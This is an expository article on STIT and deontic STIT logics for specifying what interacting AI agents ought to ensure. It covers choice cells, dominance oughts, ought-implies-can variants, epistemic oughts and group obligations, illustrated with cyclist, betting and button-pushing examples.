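# Logics of seeing-to-it for specifying the obligations of interacting AI agents

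## How the logic describes agents, choices and open futures

STIT logics (short for "seeing to it that") are formal languages for describing what agents ensure by their choices when those choices only partly determine the future. Philosophers built the first of them to analyse action and free will. Computer scientists adopted them because they let a designer specify, in a form a machine can process, which agent or group of agents secures which result. Such specifications matter when several AI agents, possibly operated by different companies, share a road, a warehouse or a computer network, and no single agent controls the outcome. An engineer must then decide what each agent has to ensure and how to write it down.

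Engineers who verify software usually write their requirements in temporal logic, whose formulas describe how events unfold, such as "a collision never happens" or "every request eventually gets an answer." These formulas don't represent agents. If two delivery robots collide, "a collision never happens" is false, but the formula doesn't distinguish the robot that swerved from the one that stood still. The formulas don't represent obligations either. An engineer can use the same formula to predict that there will be no collision or to require that there be none, and only the engineer's intention distinguishes the two uses. This does little harm with one machine and one maker, because everybody knows who must meet the requirement. With several machines and makers, the formula omits the most important information, which is who must meet it.

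Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, separate four claims about a car: it will change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, it can change lanes, and it ought to change lanes. No two of these are equivalent. If a car slides across the line on a slippery patch, for example, the first claim is true but the second is false. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reject reading the necessity operator of ordinary modal logic (the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly") as "it is obligatory that", because what is necessary is true, so every obligation would be met. On that reading, if p is obligatory but false, any statement follows, so nobody could use the logic to work out what a car should do after it has broken a rule.

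### Moments, histories and choice cells

STIT models start from a tree of moments ordered by "earlier than". If m₁ and m₂ both come before m₃, then m₁ and m₂ are the same moment or one comes before the other, so no moment has two rival pasts. The tree may branch towards the future. A history is a maximal chain of moments, or one complete path through the tree. This structure is usually called "branching time", a name that Nuel Belnap, the philosopher most responsible for the theory, disliked. Müller (2014), in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*, gives the objection that histories branch but time itself never does.

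A sentence about the future is true or false only relative to both a moment and a history. Aristotle's example, "There will be a sea battle tomorrow", is true on some of the histories that run through today and false on others. Logicians therefore evaluate every formula at a pair m/h, where m is a moment and h is a history that passes through it. H(m) denotes the set of all histories through m.

At each moment m, an agent's options divide H(m), the set of histories passing through m, into choice cells, with each history in exactly one cell. By choosing, the agent rules out every history outside one cell. The other agents and chance determine which of the remaining histories occurs. Belnap's theory adds a condition that Müller sums up as "no choice before its time". If two histories stay together past m, they must lie in the same cell at m, because an agent cannot choose between them before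 they divide.

In a small example tree from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, six histories, h₁ to h₆, pass through moment m, where the agent has two choices. The first keeps h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄ open, and the second keeps h₅ and h₆ open. A statement A is true on every history except h₄. An agent who takes the second choice guarantees A, since A is true on both remaining histories. An agent who takes the first choice and ends up on h₁ also gets A, but by luck, because that choice left h₄ open. The first choice also leads to a later moment, where the agent's choices divide the four remaining histories into three cells.

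Müller stresses that these basic models leave out beliefs, goals and deliberation. A designer can therefore apply the definitions to an AI program without first deciding whether it intends anything. However, unless the designer adds operators for knowledge, an agent that knowingly brings about a harm satisfies the same formula as one that does so in complete ignorance.

### What it takes to see to something

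Three truth conditions carry most of the theory. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, state them in roughly this form:

- □φ ("φ is settled") is true at m/h when φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in H(m).
- [i]φ ("agent i sees to it that φ", the Chellas operator) is true at m/h when φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the cell of i's choice that contains h.
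- The deliberative operator is true of i and φ at m/h when [i]φ is true there and □φ is not.

Here the box means "on every history through this moment, whatever anyone now chooses", whereas in temporal logic it often means "at every later moment". The formula ◇φ means that φ is true on at least one such history. This notation distinguishes three of the four claims about the car. The claim that it will change lanes is a temporal statement about one history, the claim that it sees to it is [i]φ, and the claim that it can is ◇[i]φ, which means that some available choice guarantees the change. The fourth claim, that it ought to, needs its own operator.

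If φ is settled, it is true throughout every cell of every agent, so the Chellas operator [i]φ is true for every agent. In an example from *Session 9*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, rain is already certain, and by the Chellas definition an agent sees to it that it rains. Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, looked back at an early proposal with the same consequence and conceded that holding agents accountable for what must happen anyway is "difficult to believe". The deliberative operator is false in such cases because its extra clause requires that φ not be settled.

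The deliberative operator requires that the outcome could have been false, so an agent can see to a conjunction without seeing to each of its parts. This matters to anyone who splits a long requirement into shorter ones. Suppose it is settled that the power is on, and an agent closes a valve that could have stayed open. The agent deliberatively sees to it that the power is on and the valve is closed, because that conjunction could have been false. But the agent does not deliberatively see to it that the power is on, because that was already settled. Under the Chellas operator, which is easier to calculate with, an agent who sees to a conjunction always sees to each part.

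The deliberative operator handles omissions better, however. An agent that cannot make it rain does not refrain from making it rain. The Ruhr University Bochum notes compare two definitions of refraining. On the first, the agent does not see to φ although it has an available choice that would. On the second, the agent sees to it that it does not see to φ. The two definitions are equivalent with the deliberative operator. With the Chellas operator, the second is met whenever the agent does not see to φ, because a cell that fails to guarantee φ fails to do so on every history in it. An agent that cannot make it rain would therefore count as refraining from doing so, and an AI system with no warning to give would violate a rule against withholding warnings.

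Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, finds the idea of treating "does so that" as a modal operator in Anselm of Canterbury, around 1100. He credits Brian Chellas's 1969 work with the first explicit semantics, in which an agent sees to whatever is true in all the worlds under that agent's control. Belnap and Michael Perloff added the tree and the choice cells in 1988. Their operator referred to an earlier choice that had guaranteed the present result. In 1995, John Horty and Belnap introduced the deliberative operator, which places the choice in the present and allows the result to lie in the future. Belnap, Perloff and Ming Xu gathered the theory into a book, *Facing the Future*, in 2001. The operator now named after Chellas differs slightly from his 1969 version, which, as Herzig and Schwarzentruber point out, lacked the condition on simultaneous choices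 that later authors treat as central.

### Independence and joint choices

Independence of agents is the condition that any combination of choice cells, one for each agent, has at least one history in common. No agent can therefore make another agent's option unavailable by what it chooses at the same moment. Belnap called this rule "something happens". In an example from the Ruhr University Bochum notes, if Tim could see to it that he dances with Tom, and Tom could at the same moment see to it that they do not dance, that pair of choices would lead to no future.

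Independence implies that no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something still open, and not everybody accepts this. Suppose agent a sees to it that agent b sees to it that φ. Then for any history in a's cell, φ is true throughout the cell of b's that contains it. By independence, a's cell overlaps all of b's cells, so φ is true throughout all of them and was therefore settled. If both operators are deliberative, the claim contradicts itself, because b's part requires φ to be open. Chellas proved the corresponding result for Belnap and Perloff's operator, found it bizarre that no agent could ever see to it that another sees to something, and suggested that the independence condition be "reexamined and perhaps jettisoned". Delegation between AI agents looks like the kind of case Chellas had in mind. A designer who keeps the independence condition has to describe an instruction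 as an earlier move that shapes the situation in which the second agent chooses, not as control over the choice itself.

The computer scientist Marek Sergot, in a chapter of the volume that Müller edited, drops the independence condition. Sergot's examples include a doorway too narrow for two agents at once and a single power source that several agents must share, where some combinations of movements are impossible. The modeller can often keep independence by treating choices as attempts, so that both robots may head for the doorway and the model records what happens if both do. Sergot also reports a problem that is harder to repair. In a coarse model of one example, b sees to it that φ and a sees to it that b does so, but in a more detailed model of the same example, b no longer sees to it that φ. A verdict about who ensured what may therefore depend on how much detail the modeller includes.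 Where AI agents' logs exist at many levels of detail, I expect disputes to start with which level to use.

The choice of a group J at a moment is the intersection of its members' choices, that is, the set of histories that every member's cell leaves open. [J]φ is true when φ is true throughout that intersection. Adding members can shrink the intersection, which lets the group guarantee more. The empty group rules out no histories, so its operator is equivalent to □. If one agent sees to φ, so does every larger group containing that agent, even if the other members are idle. [J]φ therefore does not imply that every member of J contributed.

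### Two cyclists on one road

If the language has operators for settledness and choice but none for time, no formula can refer to anything beyond the present moment, and a designer can replace the tree with a set of worlds, one for each history through that moment. Each agent's choice cells become an equivalence relation, which holds between two worlds when the agent makes the same choice in both. Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove that the same formulas are true in both kinds of model, for individuals and for groups. To turn a tree into a set of worlds, they take the histories through one moment as worlds and copy the choice cells. To turn a set of worlds into a tree, they build one initial moment and one later moment for each world, and again copy the cells. Recent work such as *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) starts directly from the simpler models. Without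 operators for time, however, the language can't express "a collision never happens", only "there is no collision in this encounter".

*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives an example in which Jade and Kai cycle towards each other on a two-lane road. Each can keep to their own left or right. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide.

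| World | Jade keeps | Kai keeps | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | left | left | no |
| w₂ | right | left | yes |
| w₃ | left | right | yes |
| w₄ | right | right | no |

Jade's cells are {w₁, w₃} for left and {w₂, w₄} for right. Kai's are {w₁, w₂} and {w₃, w₄}. (A sentence in the printed text gives w₁ and w₃ as collision-free worlds. That is a slip: the model's own definition puts collisions at w₂ and w₃, so the safe worlds are w₁ and w₄.)

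In w₁, both agents keep left and there is no collision. Jade did not see to this alone, because Jade's cell also contains w₃, where Kai keeps right and they crash. Kai did not either, because Kai's cell also contains w₂, where they crash too. Jade and Kai together saw to it, because the intersection of their cells contains only w₁. They did so deliberatively, because w₂ and w₃ show that a collision was possible. Neither could have ensured safety alone by choosing differently, since each of the four individual cells contains one safe world and one crash. No choice of Jade's could therefore satisfy a requirement that Jade alone ensure there is no collision. By the same reasoning, the pair jointly saw to the crash at w₂, and the operator does not divide that result between them.

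The logic that Lyon and van Berkel study has operators for single agents only, yet it can express much of this. At w₁, Jade sees to it that Jade keeps left, Kai sees to it that Kai keeps left, and it is settled that there is no collision if both keep left. Together, these three statements imply safety. The designer has replaced a result that neither cyclist controls with two actions, one controlled by each cyclist, and a fact about the road that links them to the result. Traffic law similarly tells each cyclist which side to take.

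The example also shows what independence excludes. If a modeller deletes the two crash worlds because the cyclists are sensible, Jade's cell for keeping left contains only w₁, where Kai keeps left too. In the reduced model, Jade therefore sees to it that Kai keeps left, but this control over Kai comes only from deleting the crashes. Independence rules out the reduced model because it has no world where Jade keeps left and Kai keeps right.

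Models grow quickly because they must include every combination of the agents' choices. Each combination needs at least one world of its own, so two agents with two options each require at least four worlds, and ten such agents require at least 1,024.

### Two questions for a machine

Once the duties and powers of several agents are written as formulas, an engineer can give a computer two kinds of problem. Model checking asks whether a formula is true in a given model, while satisfiability asks whether any model makes it true. Satisfiability also covers whether one formula follows from others, because a formula holds in every model exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

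Model checking tests whether a system, as modelled, behaves as required. In the example of Jade and Kai, checking whether Jade sees to it that there is no collision at w₁ means looking up w₁ and w₃ in the table. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a model-checking algorithm for obligations. The result is only as good as the model, and for a learned agent somebody must first produce one. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) makes this difficulty explicit. Reinforcement learning trains an agent in a Markov decision process, a description of states, actions, probabilities and rewards, while the agent's obligations are formulas about STIT models. Verification therefore depends on translating the Markov decision process into a STIT model.

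Satisfiability is checked at an earlier stage, when there are rules but no system yet. Suppose a draft specification says that at a given moment agent a can ensure that a valve is open and agent b can ensure that the same valve is closed: ◇[a]open and ◇[b]¬open. By independence, the cell with which a guarantees an open valve must share a world with the cell with which b guarantees a closed one. The valve would be both open and closed in that world, so no model exists. A satisfiability procedure shows before anything is built that no design can meet the specification, whereas a model checker would only reject designs one at a time. If a set of rules is satisfiable, some possible system obeys it, but that is no evidence that the system in the warehouse does. Lyon and van Berkel make the same distinction between their own procedure, which takes any formula and returns a proof or a counter-model,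 and the model checker for cars.

How hard these problems are depends on the operators in the language. Computer scientists sort problems by the time or memory that an algorithm needs as the input grows, here mostly the length of the formula:

- NP: a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, i.e. time bounded by a fixed power of the input length.
- PSPACE: a computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
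- EXPTIME: a computer can solve it in time exponential in a polynomial of the input length.
- NEXPTIME: a "yes" answer has a certificate that may be exponentially long and that a computer can check in exponential time.
- 2EXPTIME: a computer can solve it in doubly exponential time, an exponential of an exponential.
- Undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer on every input and always stops.

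Each of the first five classes contains the ones before it, and a problem is "complete" for a class when it is among the hardest in it. All of these labels describe worst cases, so a short specification may be quick to decide even in a logic whose worst case is very hard. Undecidability is a different kind of obstacle, and Herzig and Schwarzentruber found that it arises once the logic allows operators for arbitrary groups of three or more agents.

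## Defining what one agent ought to do

Philosophers test definitions of "ought" mostly on small invented cases in which the right answer seems clear. A plainly wrong answer in one case is enough to reject a definition. Passing every known case proves much less, because someone may think of a new case that the definition fails, and a reader who judges an old case differently has no reason to accept the result. The method has still been useful in STIT logic, where it first led to the rejection of the most obvious definition of an agent's duty.

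### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

To represent which futures are better than others, a model usually assigns each history a number, called its value or utility. "It ought to be that φ", written Oφ, is true at a moment if φ is true on all the best histories through that moment. It then seems that agent i ought to see to it that φ when O[i]φ is true, that is, when i sees to it that φ on every best history. Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, points out that logicians have often made no distinction between an agent's duty to act in some way and the claim that it ought to be the case that the agent acts in that way.

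The definition seems to get some cases right. In an example from Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10*, Albert is competing for a medal. If he makes a full effort, the result is either a win, worth 8, or a good performance without a medal, worth 5. If he does only what is good enough, the result is worth 2. Albert wins on the best history, so it ought to be that he wins. But even on that history he does not see to it that he wins, because he could make a full effort and still lose. The definition therefore gives Albert a duty to make the effort but no duty to win.

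The definition gives the wrong result in Horty's gambling case. An agent can gamble a stake of 5 or keep it. If it gambles, it ends up with either 10 or nothing, and it cannot control which. The best history is the one on which the agent gambles and wins, and on that history it sees to it that it gambles, so the definition implies that the agent ought to gamble.

The odds don't affect the duty, because the model contains no probabilities. The agent would have the same duty if the ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, or if the top prize were 5.01. Under this definition, the duty depends only on the best possible outcome of each choice. This caused no problem in Albert's case, because even the worst result of a full effort is better than the result of a half-hearted one. But an AI system managing someone's savings under this definition would have a duty to stake them on any bet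 whose top prize exceeded every safe return.

### The dominance ought

Horty's replacement, which he published in 1996 in *Agency and obligation* and developed in the 2001 book, borrows an idea from the study of choice under uncertainty. It compares whole choices and ignores single lucky histories. The definition has four steps, which van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, restate for models made of worlds:

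- A state, for agent i at a moment, is one combination of the other agents' simultaneous choices. To form one, take a choice cell for each of the other agents and keep the histories that all these cells share.
- Choice L is at least as good as choice K in state S when every history in both L and S has at least as high a value as every history in both K and S.
- L weakly dominates K when L is at least as good as K in every state. L strictly dominates K when, in addition, K does not weakly dominate L.
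- If i has finitely many choices, i ought to see to it that φ, written ⊗ᵢφ, when φ is true throughout every choice that no other choice strictly dominates.

In the gambling case no other agent acts, so there is one state, which contains all the histories. Keeping the money yields 5, while gambling yields either 10 or 0, so neither choice dominates the other. The agent therefore has a duty to do only what both choices guarantee. Since one guarantees that the agent gambles and the other guarantees that it does not, it has no duty either way. The result is the same if a croupier settles the bet by a simultaneous choice, because there are then two states, and gambling is better in one and worse in the other.

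"No duty either way" is a sensible answer for someone with 5 to spend, but it also leaves an agent free to stake a client's pension on the one-in-a-million ticket. A logic needs probabilities to forbid that, and *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) adds them. The dominance ought uses only the order of the values, so a designer has to rank the outcomes but doesn't have to say how much worse one is than another.

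Comparing actions state by state matters once agents interact. Suppose a warehouse robot can signal before it turns, while a second robot chooses at the same moment to drive slowly or fast. If the second robot drives slowly, signalling has a value of 10 and not signalling has a value of 9. If it drives fast, the values are 5 and 4. Signalling is better whatever the second robot does, so it strictly dominates, and the first robot ought to signal. If the comparison ignored states, the value of 9 for not signalling when the second robot is slow would be compared with the value of 5 for signalling when it is fast. Neither action would then dominate, and the first robot would have no obligation to signal.

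States cover only what the other agents do at the same moment. Because their later actions remain open, each choice has a range of possible values, and the wider these ranges are, the more likely they are to overlap. The dominance ought will therefore often give no duty when much is still undecided. Part of the remedy is to judge whole plans instead of single choices, which requires oughts defined over strategies.

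The last step is limited to finitely many choices because the definition above can fail without that limit. Suppose an agent may name any whole number and receives that many points. The next number always dominates, so no choice is undominated, and the definition makes everything obligatory, including contradictions. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* gives a rough version that avoids this problem, in which the agent ought to see to it that φ if every action that does not guarantee φ is dominated by one that does. But every odd number has a larger even number and vice versa, so this version obliges the agent both to name an even number and to name an odd one.

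Horty's full clause solves this problem by making φ obligatory only if, for every choice K that fails to guarantee φ, some choice L strictly dominates K and guarantees φ, and every choice that weakly dominates L also guarantees φ. The agent then has neither a duty to name an even number nor a duty to name an odd one. It does have a duty to name at least 100, another to name at least 1,000, and so on without end. It can fulfil any one of these duties, but no choice fulfils them all. The problem does not arise for a controller with finitely many settings, where the short definition and the full clause agree.

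### Marking allowed choices instead of assigning values

The example of the two cyclists, Jade and Kai, shows that the values of outcomes do not always determine what one agent ought to do. Each safe world has a value of 1 and each crash a value of 0. If Kai keeps left, Jade does better on the left, and if Kai keeps right, Jade does better on the right. Neither of Jade's choices dominates the other, so Jade has no duty to take either side, and the same is true of Kai.

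Lyon and van Berkel assume that both cyclists are under UK law, which requires them to keep left, and they write this rule into the model without using any values. For each agent i, the designer marks some of the worlds at the present moment as allowed. At least one world must be allowed, and if one world in a choice cell is allowed, every world in that cell must be. Then ⊗ᵢφ is true when φ is true at every world allowed for i.

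Jade's allowed worlds are w₁ and w₃, the two in which Jade keeps left, and Kai's are w₁ and w₂. Jade therefore ought to see to it that Jade keeps left. Jade has no duty to ensure that there is no collision, because Jade's allowed worlds include w₃, where Kai rides on the wrong side and they crash. If both cyclists do their duty, the outcome is w₁, where they do not collide.

Permissions need more care in this language. Lyon and van Berkel treat "i is permitted to see to it that φ" as true when φ is true in at least one of i's allowed worlds. Since w₃ is allowed for Jade and contains a crash, "Jade is permitted to see to it that there is a collision" is true. This means only that Jade can obey the law and still be in a crash. A designer who showed a regulator the formula in its usual English reading would appear to have given Jade permission to cause one.

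Van Berkel and Lyon proved that models with marks and models with values make exactly the same formulas valid, in a language with operators for settledness, choice, past and future as well as obligation. For one direction, they start from a model with marks and add values that reproduce every duty in it. For the other, they show that their axioms hold in all models with values and suffice to derive everything that is valid in models with marks. When there are finitely many choices, one can also convert values to marks directly by marking the choices that no other choice strictly dominates.

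For Jade and Kai, it is enough to give w₁ a value of 1 and every other world 0. If Kai keeps left, Jade gets 1 by keeping left and 0 by keeping right. If Kai keeps right, Jade gets 0 either way. Keeping left, as the law requires, now strictly dominates keeping right. But w₄, where both ride on the right and pass safely, has the same value as the two crashes. The values depend only on whether both riders obeyed the law, so a designer should not give them to a learning system as a measure of harm.

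A designer whose agent's duties come from a statute, a contract or a company rulebook doesn't have to invent a reward that happens to produce them. Van Berkel and Lyon give the same motive, that moral problems are usually hard to quantify. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) uses deontic STIT logic for legal notions such as persistent duties. Marks are also easier to turn into rules of proof, as Lyon (2021) did in *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications*.

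Marks also have drawbacks. Someone still has to decide which choices "drive with due care" allows at each moment. Marks do not rank violations by seriousness, so they cannot help a car that must break some rule choose the least serious breach. And because each agent must have at least one allowed choice, the model cannot represent two laws that together forbid everything the agent can do. The designer has to resolve such a conflict before writing the model.

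Values also cause a problem once the logic includes time. Horty gave each complete history a single value that never changes, and van Berkel and Lyon found that this works badly when the only values are 0 and 1. If the values encode the traffic law and Jade breaks it by riding on the right, every history still open is worth 0, and every later choice is as good as every other. From then on, Jade ought to ensure only what is already settled, and so has no duty to brake or to stop and help Kai. Van Berkel and Lyon's equivalence theorem avoids this problem by letting a history have different values at different moments. With marks, the designer can mark a new set of choices after the breach.

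### Ought implies can

If i ought to see to it that φ, then i has a choice that guarantees φ. In symbols, ⊗ᵢφ implies ◇[i]φ. With marked choices, this holds because at least one whole cell is allowed and φ is true throughout it. Philosophers have long argued over whether "ought implies can" should mean this or something weaker or stronger. In their 2020 conference paper *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon formalise ten versions from that debate.

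They begin with looser models. Each agent still has a set of ideal worlds, but the set may be empty, may include worlds outside the present moment, and may contain part of a choice cell without the rest. Here ⊗ᵢφ means only "it ought to be the case for i that φ". Four optional conditions tighten the models:

- Consistency: each agent has at least one ideal world.
- Presence: every ideal world belongs to the present moment.
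- Whole choices: if a world is ideal for an agent, so is the rest of the agent's cell that contains it.
- Ideal choice: at least one cell is ideal throughout.

The table gives what each version takes a duty to imply, and the conditions that make the version a theorem.

| "Ought" implies | If φ is a duty of agent i, then | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬φ is not also a duty: ¬⊗ᵢ¬φ | consistency |
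| Actual possibility | φ can come true now: ◇φ | consistency, presence |
| Ability | i can ensure φ: ◇[i]φ | presence, ideal choice |
| Violability | φ can fail: ◇¬φ | none* |
| Refrainability | i can refrain from ensuring φ: ◇[i]¬[i]φ | none* |
| Opportunity | φ can come true or fail: ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | consistency, presence* |
| Ability and opportunity | i can ensure φ, and φ can fail: ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇¬φ | presence, ideal choice* |
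| Control | i can ensure φ and can ensure ¬φ: ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | presence, ideal choice* |
| Normative possibility | it ought to be that φ is possible: ⊗ᵢ◇φ | none |
| Normative ability | it ought to be that i can ensure φ: ⊗ᵢ◇[i]φ | whole choices |

The asterisks mark versions that hold only for a narrower kind of duty. In all these models an agent "ought" to ensure whatever is true everywhere, such as that it either rains or does not, and nobody can violate that. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore count φ as a duty in these rows only if φ can fail. In the row for control, the agent must be able to make it fail. This makes violability and half of control true by definition. They concede that the restriction may look ad hoc.

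Their examples show how the weaker versions differ. Opening a window is logically possible for somebody tied to a chair, but not actually possible now. An eclipse of the moon may be actually possible, but nobody has the ability to bring one about. The two strongest versions differ when a robot can either lock a door, which keeps it shut, or leave it unlocked, in which case the wind may or may not blow it open. The robot has both the ability and the opportunity to keep the door shut, but it lacks control because neither choice guarantees an open door. If a logic limited duties to what the agent controls, the robot could not be obliged to lock the door, so control is a poor requirement for safety rules.

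The example of Jade and Kai shows why the choice between actual possibility and ability matters. A strict regulator might want to hold Jade answerable for every collision. If the two safe worlds, w₁ and w₄, are ideal for Jade, then consistency and presence hold, and it ought to be the case for Jade that there is no collision. The conditions on choices fail, however, because each of Jade's cells contains one ideal world and one world with a crash. A logic without those conditions can therefore express strict liability, in which an agent answers for a result it had no way to ensure. If the ideal-choice condition is added, the regulator's rule and the facts of the road cannot be satisfied together, and a checker would reject the draft.

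Either behaviour can be appropriate. A company that writes instructions for its own robots will want the checker to reject duties the robots cannot fulfil. A legislator who wants manufacturers to pay for accidents may prefer the looser logic. Van Berkel and Lyon do not choose among the ten, but they show which commitments follow from others. Anyone who accepts the ability version must also accept logical and actual possibility, whereas normative ability is independent of all three. The dominance ought satisfies all four conditions, so a designer who adopts it accepts the ability version, intentionally or not.

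### Duties of agents that cannot tell situations apart

In the definitions so far, an agent's duties do not depend on what it knows. Criminal law does consider a person's knowledge, as part of mens rea (the "guilty mind"), and in 2011 the computer scientist Jan Broersen published a STIT logic that distinguishes modes of mens rea. Such logics add a knowledge operator Kᵢ. The formula Kᵢφ, "i knows that φ", is true when φ is true in every situation that i cannot tell apart from the actual one. Kᵢ[i]φ then means that i knowingly sees to it that φ. A pump controller that releases a toxic chemical from a mislabelled tank sees to it that the chemical is released, but not knowingly.

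The rules "never release the chemical" and "never knowingly release the chemical" are different formulas, and a controller with no sensors can never break the second. A designer who uses the second rule needs to give the controller a separate duty to find out what is in the tank.

Putting "knows that" in front of the dominance ought does not give an ignorant agent usable instructions. Horty showed this in 2019 with three betting cases, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen set out in detail in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019). One agent places a coin on a table, heads or tails up, and hides it. A second agent then bets heads, bets tails or refrains. In all three cases a correct bet wins 10 and a wrong one wins nothing, but refraining earns 5 in one case, 10 in another and nothing in the last.

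Suppose that refraining yields 5. The coin already shows heads or tails when the second agent chooses. If it shows heads, betting heads is certain to win 10 and dominates the alternatives. If it shows tails, the same is true of betting tails. The agent therefore ought to gamble in both situations. Since these are the only two it considers possible, it knows that it ought to gamble, so the dominance ought fails to remove this duty as intended.

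The duty returns only because of the order of the moves. If the first agent placed the coin at the moment of the bet, heads and tails would be two states, no choice would dominate, and there would be no duty, even though the table would look the same to the agent making the bet.

The other two cases raise different problems. When refraining pays 10, the agent clearly ought to refrain, because that guarantees the full prize. But if the coin shows heads, betting heads is just as good, so the dominance ought does not require the agent to refrain. When refraining pays nothing, the agent knows that it ought to win, because the best choice guarantees a win in both situations. But it cannot act on this knowledge, because it cannot knowingly win. So "ought implies can" holds only if "can" does not mean "can knowingly".

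The problem arises because each choice cell belongs to a single moment, so betting heads when the coin shows heads and betting heads when it shows tails are separate cells with no history in common. An agent that does not know which side the coin shows can follow the instruction "bet heads" in either situation, but it cannot follow "take the winning cell", just as a program cannot respond differently to two situations that give it identical inputs. To guide such an agent, an ought must rank actions that the agent can perform in both situations without knowing which one it is in.

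*Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) had supplied the missing notion of an action type. An action type, such as betting heads, is something an agent can carry out at different moments, possibly with different results. Horty's epistemic ought ranks action types by comparing them across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. These situations now play the role that states played before. Each pair in the table lists the payoff if the coin shows heads, then the payoff if it shows tails.

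| Reward for refraining | Bet heads | Bet tails | Refrain | Dominance ought in each situation | Ought over action types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | gamble and win | no duty to gamble or to refrain |
| 10 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 10, 10 | get 10, by a correct bet or by refraining | refrain |
| 0 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 | gamble and win | gamble, with no duty to win |

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen reach these verdicts without action types, which they think have drawbacks. Horty's models represent an agent's ignorance as a relation between whole moments, so an agent cannot know which action it is performing. The models also require that moments an agent cannot tell apart offer it the same action types. No finite list of axioms in the logic's ordinary language captures that condition, which makes it harder to automate proofs.

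Their alternative has two oughts. The objective ought is Horty's dominance ought. For the subjective ought, they represent ignorance as a relation between moment-history pairs, so the agent cannot distinguish betting heads when the coin is heads up from betting heads when it is tails up, but can distinguish betting heads from betting tails. They group indistinguishable actions into clusters and compare the clusters in every situation the agent considers possible. The clusters serve the same purpose as types, but the model derives them from what the agent can tell apart instead of from labels the designer attaches.

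(In the case where refraining pays nothing, the paper lists refraining among the subjectively best actions. By its own definition that is a slip: betting heads never pays less than refraining and pays more if the coin shows heads. Their verdict that the agent has no subjective duty to win is unaffected, but the agent does acquire a subjective duty to bet.)

Neither the objective nor the subjective ought implies the other. When refraining yields 10, the agent subjectively ought to refrain but has no objective duty to. When refraining yields nothing, the agent objectively ought to win but has no subjective duty to. Both oughts are useful. In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's example, a doctor ought to stop a patient's bleeding, but a doctor who doesn't know how should be excused. The objective ought is a standard for judging the outcome, and the subjective ought is a standard for judging the doctor.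 The subjective ought is the one to put in an AI agent's instructions because, under two of the axioms, an agent always knows its subjective duties and can always knowingly fulfil them.

These guarantees depend on a restrictive assumption about knowledge. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen assume that an agent knows only what it brings about itself or what is already settled (Kᵢφ implies [i]φ). Suppose that one robot knows that another is turning left at this moment. By the assumption, the first robot sees to it that the second turns left, which the independence of agents rules out as long as the second robot has any other option. An agent that can predict another agent's next move from its source code therefore never counts as knowing that move in advance, unless the designer models the move as already settled.

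## Defining what a group ought to do

Neither Jade nor Kai can ensure a safe encounter alone, but together they can, so a designer might place the duty to avoid a collision on the pair. Horty extended the dominance ought to groups in *Group Oughts* (2001), a chapter of *Agency and deontic logic*. The extended definition treats a group J as if it were one large agent:

- An option of J is a combination of choices, one for each member.
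- A state for J is a combination of simultaneous choices by everybody outside J.
- J ought to see to it that φ, written ⊗(J)φ, when φ is true throughout every option of J that no other option strictly dominates (again for finitely many choices).

If J includes every agent, there is only one state, and the options are compared directly by the values of their outcomes. Jade and Kai have four joint options, of which two are safe and worth 1 and two lead to a crash and are worth 0. Only the safe options are undominated, so the pair ought to see to it that there is no collision. The pair has no duty to keep left, because keeping right together is just as good.

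### Duties that do not pass between a pair and its members

In an example that Horty took from the philosopher Donald Regan, two agents called Whiff and Poof each have a button. Each must decide, without influencing the other, whether to push it. The table gives the value of each outcome.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

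For the pair, pushing both buttons is better than every other option, so the pair ought to see to it that both push. The pair therefore ought to see to it that Whiff pushes, but Whiff itself has no duty to push. Pushing is better if Poof pushes and worse if Poof does not, so neither of Whiff's choices dominates the other. The same is true of Poof. If both leave their buttons alone, the pair has failed in its duty and lost 4 units of value, though neither agent has failed in a duty of its own.

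An older approach, which judges each agent by what the other actually does, does no better here. If Poof does not push, Whiff ought not to push either, and vice versa. So if neither pushes, both agents comply but produce 6 instead of 10.

Neither agent's duty implies that both should push, even though each can see that 10 is the best result and can expect the other to see it too. Two sensible people may well both push for that reason, but if Poof's button is jammed, the result is 6 units worse when Whiff pushes than when Whiff doesn't. Two AI agents from different companies may have no grounds for expecting each other to push unless somebody writes that behaviour into both specifications.

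A member can also have a duty that the group lacks. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) illustrate this in *The irreducibility of collective obligations* with a drowning swimmer whom either Angela or Bob could save, Angela by swimming out and Bob by taking a boat. An outcome has a value of 1 if the swimmer survives and 0 otherwise.

| | Bob takes the boat | Bob stays ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Angela swims | 1 | 1 |
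| Angela stays ashore | 1 | 0 |

Angela ought to swim, because swimming is no worse for her than staying ashore whatever Bob does, and it is better if Bob stays ashore. The pair has no duty to see to it that Angela swims, because one of its three best outcomes is that Bob takes the boat while she stays ashore. Angela has her duty because Bob might do nothing, but the pair controls what Bob does and doesn't need to guard against that.

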